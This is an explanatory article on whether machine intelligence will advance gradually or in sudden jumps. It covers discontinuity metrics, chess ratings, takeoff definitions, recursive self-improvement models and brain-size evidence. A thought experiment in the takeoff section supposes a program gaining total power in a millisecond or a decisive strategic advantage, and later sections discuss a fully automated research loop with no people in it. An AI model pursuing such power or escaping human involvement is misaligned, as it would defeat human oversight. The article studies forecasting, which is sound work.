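# Arguments for sudden jumps and threshold effects in machine intelligence

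## Discontinuity, threshold and takeoff defined

People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how it will become far more capable. Some expect AI to cross a threshold and then improve, or change the world, much faster than its past record suggests. Others expect progress that may be very fast but continues earlier trends, with each system somewhat better than the last.

In September 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) debated on a chat server whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. Christiano, as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises his view, expects investment and ability to ramp up together, so that the world already looks pretty strange by the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Yudkowsky expects the arrival of AGI to be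 the break itself, a phase change like water turning to steam. AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields.

Both men think progress will be extremely rapid once machines match people. They differ over how much happens before that.

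### How AI systems improve

A modern language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The network takes a stretch of text and guesses the next word or word fragment. A computer scores how wrong the guess was, and this score is called the loss. The computer then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process over trillions of fragments. Developers do not program in the rules of grammar or chemistry. They later refine the model for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, on a large international assessment of the science, a growing share of improvement efforts goes into post-training.

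All of this takes compute, or computing resources, which developers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which covers the same assessment. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to perform that many. Better algorithms also matter. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* multiplies compute by the quality of the algorithms to get "effective compute", so a method that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute.

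A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to many training runs, and it relates what goes in to how well the model predicts. A common form is:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent. This smooth curve is one reason many people expect AI progress to be smooth too. But the law covers only average prediction error, not whether a model can write a working program or prove a theorem. Those abilities could in principle arrive much less evenly than the loss falls.

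### Measuring a jump

The most usable definition of a jump comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the work of a research group that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasting. A discontinuity happens when a particular advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would lead one to expect. Its size is in years of progress at the old rate:

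discontinuity in years = (value reached − value the trend predicted) ÷ the trend's yearly gain

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example in which a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800, when the trend predicted 610. The extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the earlier rate, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred, so this one is substantial but just short of large.

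The formula for measuring discontinuities has some odd consequences. If a metric doesn't change for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the formula gives zero, because the earlier trend would have led to the same level. The first example of anything counts as an infinite jump, because there was no earlier progress. The number of Xootr scooters, for instance, went from zero to one on the first day of production. AI Impacts sets these first cases aside because every new product has one and they have little bearing on whether an existing trend will break.

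A bigger problem is that somebody has to decide what the trend was. Suppose a measure rises from 100 to 200 over ten years and then reaches 400 a year later. If the trend was linear, the measure was gaining 10 a year and should have reached 210, so the discontinuity is 19 years, which is above the ten-year minimum. If the trend was exponential, the measure was doubling every decade, and the same formula is applied to the logarithms of the values. The rise to 400 is then one more doubling, or ten years' progress in one year, so the discontinuity is nine years, which is below the minimum.

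AI Impacts chooses the shape of the trend by judgement, leaning towards exponential when the data are ambiguous, and starts a new trend when growth seems to have settled into a faster mode. Starting new trends can change the result. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the history of land speed records when it used a single straight trend, but found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it split the records into several straight trends.

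Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on the measure. A new cotton gin might change the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injured workers by different amounts. If it doubles a worker's output but also doubles the cost of each working day, output per worker jumps while cost per bale stays the same. One can also invent a measure to show a jump. The group's example is weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, over the period when her household found out which grocery store was cheapest. A claim that AI "will jump" is therefore incomplete without a measure that people cared about beforehand and a trend for that measure.

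### The leap in computer chess

Computer chess provides good data for trying the formula. For decades the Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and published their Elo ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them. The top program was rated 1631 at the end of 1984 and 2935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of about 57 points a year. At the end of 2008 the top program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3238.

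That is a rise of 303 points, or 5.3 years of progress at the old rate, which matches the "bit over five years" that AI Impacts reported under the date 2007. The formula subtracts the 57 points expected from the trend, which leaves 4.3 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* lists a discontinuity of four years, now dated 2008. The two figures are consistent with the same event, counted with and without the year of expected progress.

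Better hardware caused part of the jump. The association moved some programs to much newer computers when Rybka 3 entered the list, and the average program gained about 120 points. Subtracting those leaves 183 points for the software, and a discontinuity of only about two years. The software gain was real, since other rating lists that kept their hardware unchanged also showed big jumps around the same time. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) gives part of the credit to Larry Kaufman, who tuned Rybka's method of judging positions by testing it in actual play.

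After the leap, the top rating stayed flat for five years on unchanged hardware and stood at 3241 at the end of 2013. The old trend, extended from 2007, would have reached about 3275 by then, so the leap had delivered several years of gains early.

Chess also shows how a jump differs from a threshold effect, in which a small, smooth change in a cause produces a large change in its effect once the cause passes a certain level. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, programs overtook the best human in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 against Garry Kasparov's 2851, after some 49 years of improvement. The gain in rating that year was fairly ordinary. But a player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about 24 percent, and one rated 200 points above can expect about 76 percent. A program gaining 57 points a year covers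 that distance in seven years, taking the best human from clear favourite to clear underdog. The results of matches between people and machines would therefore have changed much more abruptly than the programs' ratings.

### Inputs, capability and effects

The same distinction matters for AI in general, because a break can occur in the inputs to AI systems, in what the systems can do, or in their effects on the world. A company that suddenly spends twenty times as much on a training run creates a jump in compute, but if ability rises only slowly with compute, the resulting model may still be an ordinary improvement. Inputs could also grow steadily while some ability rises suddenly.

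The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI improves around human level, from "impact takeoff", how quickly AI's influence on the world grows. People can expect a large gap between the two. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work.

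A technology's effects can jump even when its capability improves gradually. AI Impacts discusses the case of self-driving cars, which need to be acceptable at every part of driving before anyone deploys them. By that time they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Even if that skill had improved gradually for years in the laboratory, bicycle safety would jump when the cars went on sale. The group doubts that this happens often, since new machines usually take over a job in pieces, with people covering for their weaknesses.

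AI Impacts concludes that copying a very capable program can amplify a jump in machine intelligence that has already happened, but that it is hard to see how copying could create one. Developers could soon run a great many copies of such a program, but this is true of all software. When a new audio player spreads quickly to millions of computers, it replaces a slightly worse player on each of them. The argument assumes that a slightly worse program exists and is already widely used, which people who believe in a sudden break deny in the case of AGI.

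### Jump, speed and date

A jump is a break from a trend, and it need not involve high speed. Computer chess had one while improving by 57 points a year. A measure that doubles every month for five years grows extraordinarily fast but contains no jump, because after the first few months anyone could have predicted the rest by extending the trend. Such progress is called "fast but continuous". The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes a similar distinction, describing each successive GPT model as a significant improvement but not a complete surprise given its scale and better training.

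People who agree on when AI will match human researchers can still disagree about how fast progress will be afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical work of making chips and everything else in the supply chain, so the transformation takes some years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or just to keep it at its old pace.

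The term "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion. It often refers to a world in which fairly good AI speeds up research before very good AI exists. If superintelligence takes the same amount of research with or without that speedup, the "slow" world gets there sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people will predictably take "slow" to mean "a long way off".

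### Two definitions of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or in which its economic effects become extreme. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarizes his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). Duration is easy to understand and bears directly on how long governments would have to react, but the end points are hard to define. Machines are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it is hard to say when a takeoff starts. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic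 value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Without that ordering, the condition would be trivial, because any one-year doubling falls within a four-year interval in which output at least doubles, provided the economy isn't shrinking. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas an economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years.

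"Slow" in this sense can be pretty wild. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* has a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Here it is with human output held at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
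| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Over the first four years total output falls just short of doubling, and a little growth in human output closes the gap. Total output then doubles in the fifth year alone. So the borderline between slow and fast is roughly where AI output triples each year, and a takeoff that only just counts as slow goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year in about five years. By Bostrom's definitions, a transition of that length would be moderate. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would rise by only about an eighth before the first year in which it doubled, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

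AI Impacts checked whether the world economy had ever failed the general form of this test by doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming. Estimates for such remote periods are very sparse, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such failure in about five thousand years.

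### A program that takes over in a millisecond

The dispute can't be about continuity in the mathematical sense, because almost any physical process looks continuous under enough magnification. Even if somebody started a program in a world much like the present one and it had total power over everything a millisecond later, its progress could be called continuous. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes three million cycles in a millisecond, so one could plot the program's power at each cycle and draw a smooth curve through the points.

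If a program gains total power in a millisecond, the takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition, since his fast band starts at minutes. Christiano's test is harder to apply. If economic output then explodes, the takeoff counts as fast because no four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling. But the program may have no interest in making anything that economic statistics count. The one-year doubling might then never come, and the test could not classify the takeoff. Economic output measures only one kind of effect, and an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, before output changed.

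The years-of-progress formula works better. On any reasonable measure of what AI systems can do, the old trend predicted practically no change over one millisecond, so the whole leap counts as excess. Dividing it by the old yearly gain gives a discontinuity of at least many decades, however smooth the curve looks inside the millisecond.

A gradualist could still argue that even extremely fast growth continues an existing trend. Some curves grow without limit as they approach a fixed date, doubling every time the remaining time halves, so growth in the last millisecond is enormous but still follows the trend. An intelligence explosion, the proposed feedback loop in which each improvement to AI speeds up the next, could follow such a curve. AI Impacts accepts that this loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, though people living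 through it might find the difference hard to notice.

The two cases leave different records. A curve of this kind goes through about 35 doublings between one year before the end and the final millisecond, with one in the first six months, another in the next three, and so on. People taking measurements would have seen the pace pick up. If somebody simply started a program, there would have been nothing to see beforehand. But a table with one entry a year, like the list of year-end chess champions, would miss all 35 doublings and show a single enormous jump.

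## Critical mass and self-improving machines

The usual analogy for a sudden jump in machine intelligence comes from nuclear physics. A small lump of uranium is almost inert, but one above a certain mass, called the critical mass, can sustain a chain reaction. If machine intelligence has a similar threshold, people could improve AI gradually for decades until it began improving itself far faster than they had.

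### Turing, Good and Yudkowsky

In 1950, Alan Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor, and an idea to a neutron entering from outside. The comparison appears in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test. The disturbance from each neutron dies away in a pile below critical size, but in a large enough pile it keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "sub-critical", because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few could turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether anyone could make a machine that did the same.

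Turing was writing about how a mind responds to ideas, not about machines that redesign themselves. The statistician I. J. Good, his wartime colleague, turned the image into a forecast. In 1959 he wrote that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". If so, there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many extremely good ones.

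The first half of that forecast now looks wrong, because AI became useful to researchers long before it could do a researcher's job. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mentions several AI researchers who thought a code-completion tool had roughly doubled their programming productivity.

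Good's better-known argument dates from 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably happen. But his argument leaves out how long each generation would take to design. If each took twice as long as the one before, machines would keep improving without an explosion.

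In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky used nuclear fission as a model of self-improving AI. He argued that a process that feeds back on itself should either peter out or grow uncontrollably. A gentle, steady rise would require further improvements to get harder at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

### The arithmetic of a pile

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is below 1, a single neutron from outside leads to this many in total, counting itself:

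1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

One neutron leads to a total of 2 neutrons at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, counting the first. When k is above 1, the total grows without limit. At k = 1.01, one neutron leads to a generation of about 21,000 after a thousand generations, and the number keeps rising until something changes the pile.

In the AI version of the analogy, an improvement takes the place of the neutron, and k is the amount of further improvement the system finds for each unit of improvement made to it. At k = 0.9, an engineer who makes the system 1 percent better ends up with a total gain of about 10 percent. People still drive progress at this stage, because the gains stop when people stop contributing improvements. When k is above 1, the system can keep improving without them.

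The formula also shows that the total climbs steeply before k reaches 1, so people can tell in advance that a pile is nearing criticality. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used this in 1942, measuring the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium to predict which layer would make the pile critical. If AI worked the same way, each human contribution would produce a larger and larger total improvement in the years before the threshold.

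A reaction that crosses the threshold can still grow slowly. Fermi's pile ran at a k of about 1.0006, and its reaction doubled roughly every two minutes, slowly enough for people to shut it down by hand. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 generations, so each lasted about a tenth of a second on average. In a bomb, a generation takes about ten billionths of a second. Whether a reaction sustains itself depends on k, but its speed also depends on the time between generations. For AI, the equivalent is the time it takes to think of an improvement, test it and train a system that uses it.

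Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than any earlier explosive, and this fact is easily confused with the critical-mass analogy. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), written for AI Impacts, separates the two. The analogy is about a single pile going from inert to extremely reactive as somebody adds material. The jump in explosive power came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, which is far stronger, with no natural source in between. Chain reactions don't explain the jump, because older explosives used them too. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to that change of energy source, so the bomb's sudden arrival gives little reason to expect AI to arrive suddenly.

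### Research as a chain reaction

Economists have a standard way to model progress that gets harder as it goes on, and Forethought applies it to AI that does AI research. Forethought starts with a toy example in which the amount of computing hardware is fixed. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

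Suppose one machine researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the number of researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

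The general version replaces papers with an equation. Let A be the level of the software, measured so that doubling A doubles the useful thinking that a given set of chips can do. Then:

yearly gain in A = constant × A^(1−b) × effort^c

The number b sets how quickly further progress gets harder. The number c sets how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

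growth rate = constant × effort^c ÷ A^b

If effort stays constant, growth slows as A rises. If human effort grows by a steady percentage each year, software growth settles at c/b times that percentage. The ratio c/b is called r, the returns to research, and is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

Once AI supplies all the effort, effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(c−b). Growth speeds up if c is larger than b (that is, if r is above 1), stays steady if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

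Forethought works through cases on both sides, starting from the moment when AI can do all the work and software is doubling once a month. The table uses c = 1 and rounds the results.

| Doubling | Time taken if r = 0.7 | Time taken if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
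| All five | 300 days | 73 days |

At r = 3, the equation gives infinite progress after about 81 days, which is impossible. Physical limits would lower r at some point, but nobody knows how far those limits lie above the first self-improving systems.

Software with r below 1 differs from a pile below critical size, where the reaction from a single neutron dies out. The software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. In the column for 0.7, it still becomes about 30 times better in ten months. Forethought reckons that this is perhaps similar to a year's improvement in the best systems at the time of writing, which also came from better hardware and higher spending. So even the "fizzle" could bring a year of very fast progress, with systems that can already do everything an AI researcher does.

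The threshold is also less sharp than the image of critical mass suggests. If doublings again start out monthly, an r of 0.95 gives about 10 doublings in the first year and an r of 1.05 gives about 15. The difference is large, but people living through that year might not be able to tell which side of the threshold they were on.

### Faster researchers and old trends

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that past trends are a poor guide to what happens once the researchers change. His main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend with brains whose speed did not change. If they had been thinking twice as fast, it would be strange for the next doubling to take the same amount of calendar time.

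Suppose that chip speeds double every two years, and that the chip designers are programs running on the chips. After the first doubling the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is over in four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much work as the last, doublings would keep arriving every two years. If each took three times as much, progress would slow down.

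In the review that gives its definition of a discontinuity, AI Impacts answers that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and factories use machine tools to make better machine tools. Anyone who expects machine self-improvement to run away therefore has to show why that loop is exceptional. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) takes a similar view of current language models. Lambert thinks self-improvement is real and expects at least a year of rapid progress at the frontier, but doesn't think it leads to a fast takeoff.

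Yudkowsky's narrower point holds in the equation, where changing the speed of the researchers changes the calendar trend too.

The size of the change and whether it lasts depend on r. The equation doesn't determine either one, and neither do the old examples, because people working at human speed remained part of every one of those loops.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this at the research group Epoch AI for several kinds of software. Forethought reports their central estimates:

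| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |

Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, the closest of the five fields to today's leading systems. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. The resulting estimate of r is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the probability that r is above 1 is about five in six.

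That figure is less reliable than it looks. Counting researchers doesn't measure changes in how good they are. The data also cover the efficiency of training a system, while the loop in the toy example depends on the efficiency of running one. The figure is biased in the other direction because efficiency data leave out new abilities, which Forethought considers the more important part of software progress.

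*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They fall on both sides of 1, with very wide uncertainty. The paper also warns that the measures of research input and output are very imperfect. Forecasts based on such estimates have the same weaknesses. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, another Forethought study, objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees.

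### Whether fixed compute blocks the loop

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. The estimates of r don't account for this constraint, because the number of chips available for experiments was multiplying during the years they cover.

A simple way to include compute is to set effort equal to the square root of the product of labour and compute, so that the two matter equally. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a model of this kind, in which researchers must work nine times as fast to find improvements three times as fast. If compute is fixed and AI supplies the labour, effort rises only with the square root of A, and growth speeds up only if r is above 2. If compute and researchers grew at similar rates in the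 past, the estimate for computer vision implies that the chance of growth speeding up is about one in seven, down from five in six.

Forethought accepts that limited compute would slow the loop, but thinks there are plausible ways around it. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips could run more of them. If the compute needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as the software improves, effort again rises in proportion to A and the threshold goes back to 1. But this may not work for ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest models. If researchers use each gain in efficiency to train a bigger model, experiments at the largest scale will still take up most of a company's chips.

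Training time is a separate obstacle. A new generation of models can take months to train, which sets a minimum time between generations unless developers shorten the runs or improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of the work in the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much coding agents help the company's researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may be due to researchers becoming better at choosing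 what to delegate.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights.

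These figures show AI supplying more of the effort, but they don't measure r. The pace of progress is better evidence, and the evaluation group METR tried to measure it at Anthropic. METR found that the company's progress on a combined index of benchmarks since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

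Cotra calculates that for overall progress to double in pace, software progress would have to be two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes. By the square-root rule, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Several months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, so Cotra roughly guesses that a tenfold speed-up is now needed. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

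If the doubling is real, AI's help has so far outweighed the growing difficulty of the work. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But the companies kept adding chips, so this doesn't test the loop with fixed compute.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people read too much into such measurements. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. On this view, even automating every such task would cause no discontinuity in most intellectual jobs. His objection assumes that people stay in the process,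 and he treats a fully closed loop, with no people in it, as a different and more dangerous case.

### Opposing forecasts

Erdil, who helped produce the estimates of r and now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent in a November 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the main question is whether AI can use a fixed pool of compute and data so much more efficiently that the loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it stalls. He doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that it can.

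Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50 percent. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a lot after that. Patel (2026) notes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that either is high enough to need a plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu argued that AGI was three decades away.

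In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness.

### Runaway growth without a break

None of these forecasts depends on a sudden jump in ability. Forethought says its analysis requires only ordinary software improvements that feed back into the research.

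The years-of-progress formula can still yield a discontinuity, depending on the trend. If r = 1.4 and the first doubling takes one month, then, ignoring the compute problem, each doubling takes about 82 percent as long as the last, and 21 of them fit into about five and a half months. If software had previously doubled every six months, Forethought's rough estimate of the pace before automation, the old exponential trend would give about one doubling in that time. The other 20 equal ten years of progress at the old rate, just enough for AI Impacts to call the discontinuity substantial.

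The same growth shows no discontinuity when measured against the accelerating curve itself. The clearest candidate for a break is the drop in doubling time from six months to one month, but even that would be gradual if AI took over the research piece by piece.

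## The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Machine intelligence could change suddenly even without a feedback loop, if there is a threshold above which a slightly better mind can do vastly more. The main evidence for such a threshold comes from human evolution, the only known case in which minds able to do science developed from minds that couldn't.

### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky made the case in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and a listener wrote down much of Yudkowsky's side in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, one of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Put together, the two versions go like this:

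1. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complex new machinery in the brain.
2. The two brains have nearly all the same parts. The main difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger.
3. The difference in power over the world is enormous. People have gone to the moon, and there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees do better.
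4. So a fairly small change in the design of a brain can cross a threshold and greatly change what its owner can do.
5. So a fairly small change to an AI system might do the same.

In this argument, chimpanzees stand in for the last common ancestor they share with humans, since humans did not descend from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the debate, and he also acknowledged that he was reasoning from a single case.

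Yudkowsky and Soares think that brains in the human lineage got slightly bigger and better at each step, and that this was enough to open a giant gap between humans and chimpanzees. They are describing a threshold effect, as with critical mass, which doesn't require a sudden change in the brain. They admit that nobody knows where the threshold for AI lies. Crossing it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of research.

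Size alone is a poor guide to capability. According to a note in the same online resource, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4, released about four years later, had 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or between five and six successive steps proportionally as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a person's. The models improved a great deal, but no single step opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

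### Counting neurons

The claim that human brains are enlarged versions of ape brains holds up fairly well. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reviews the evidence in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about ten times as large, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is about 35 times as large. A rodent brain the size of a human one would therefore have only about 12 billion neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, as expected for a primate brain of that size.

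The table combines her whole-brain figures with figures for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* and *The elephant brain in numbers*. The numbers for apes and extinct species are estimates.

| Species | Whole brain (billions of neurons) | Cerebral cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaques and baboons | | 1–3 |
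| Chimpanzee | 28 | 6–8 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 | |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 | |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 | |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 | |
| Modern human | 86 | 16 |

There is no obvious break in this series. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as modern people.

Researchers still disagree about how many neurons the human brain has. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asks whether anyone knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends that figure. Variation between people matters more here. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* covers three studies of the human cortex, one of which found between 7.2 and 14.4 billion neurons and another between 14.7 and 32 billion. The lowest of these figures is below the estimate for gorillas. Comparing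 numbers from different laboratories is risky, but the overlap suggests that neuron count can't fully explain the gap between humans and other apes.

Researchers also disagree about the brain's proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old finding that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's team found that the prefrontal region has the same share of neurons and the same relative volume in humans as in other primates. If the older figures are right, the human brain changed in proportions as well as size, though it gained no new part.

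Growth in size alone can produce new abilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of recognising the pattern ABAB, which requires remembering at least four items, so an animal that can hold only three will never see it. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) apply this idea to human thought in general, arguing that people differ from other animals through a quantitative increase in how much information they can process and share between systems such as memory, attention and learning. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says that people "have underestimated the power of incremental quantitative change".

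This theory supports the threshold argument, but it doesn't imply one big threshold. If each skill needs a different amount of memory, a growing brain picks up the skills one after another, and its overall ability could rise quite smoothly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that overall ability could still have jumped if many abilities each had to become good enough before they worked together.

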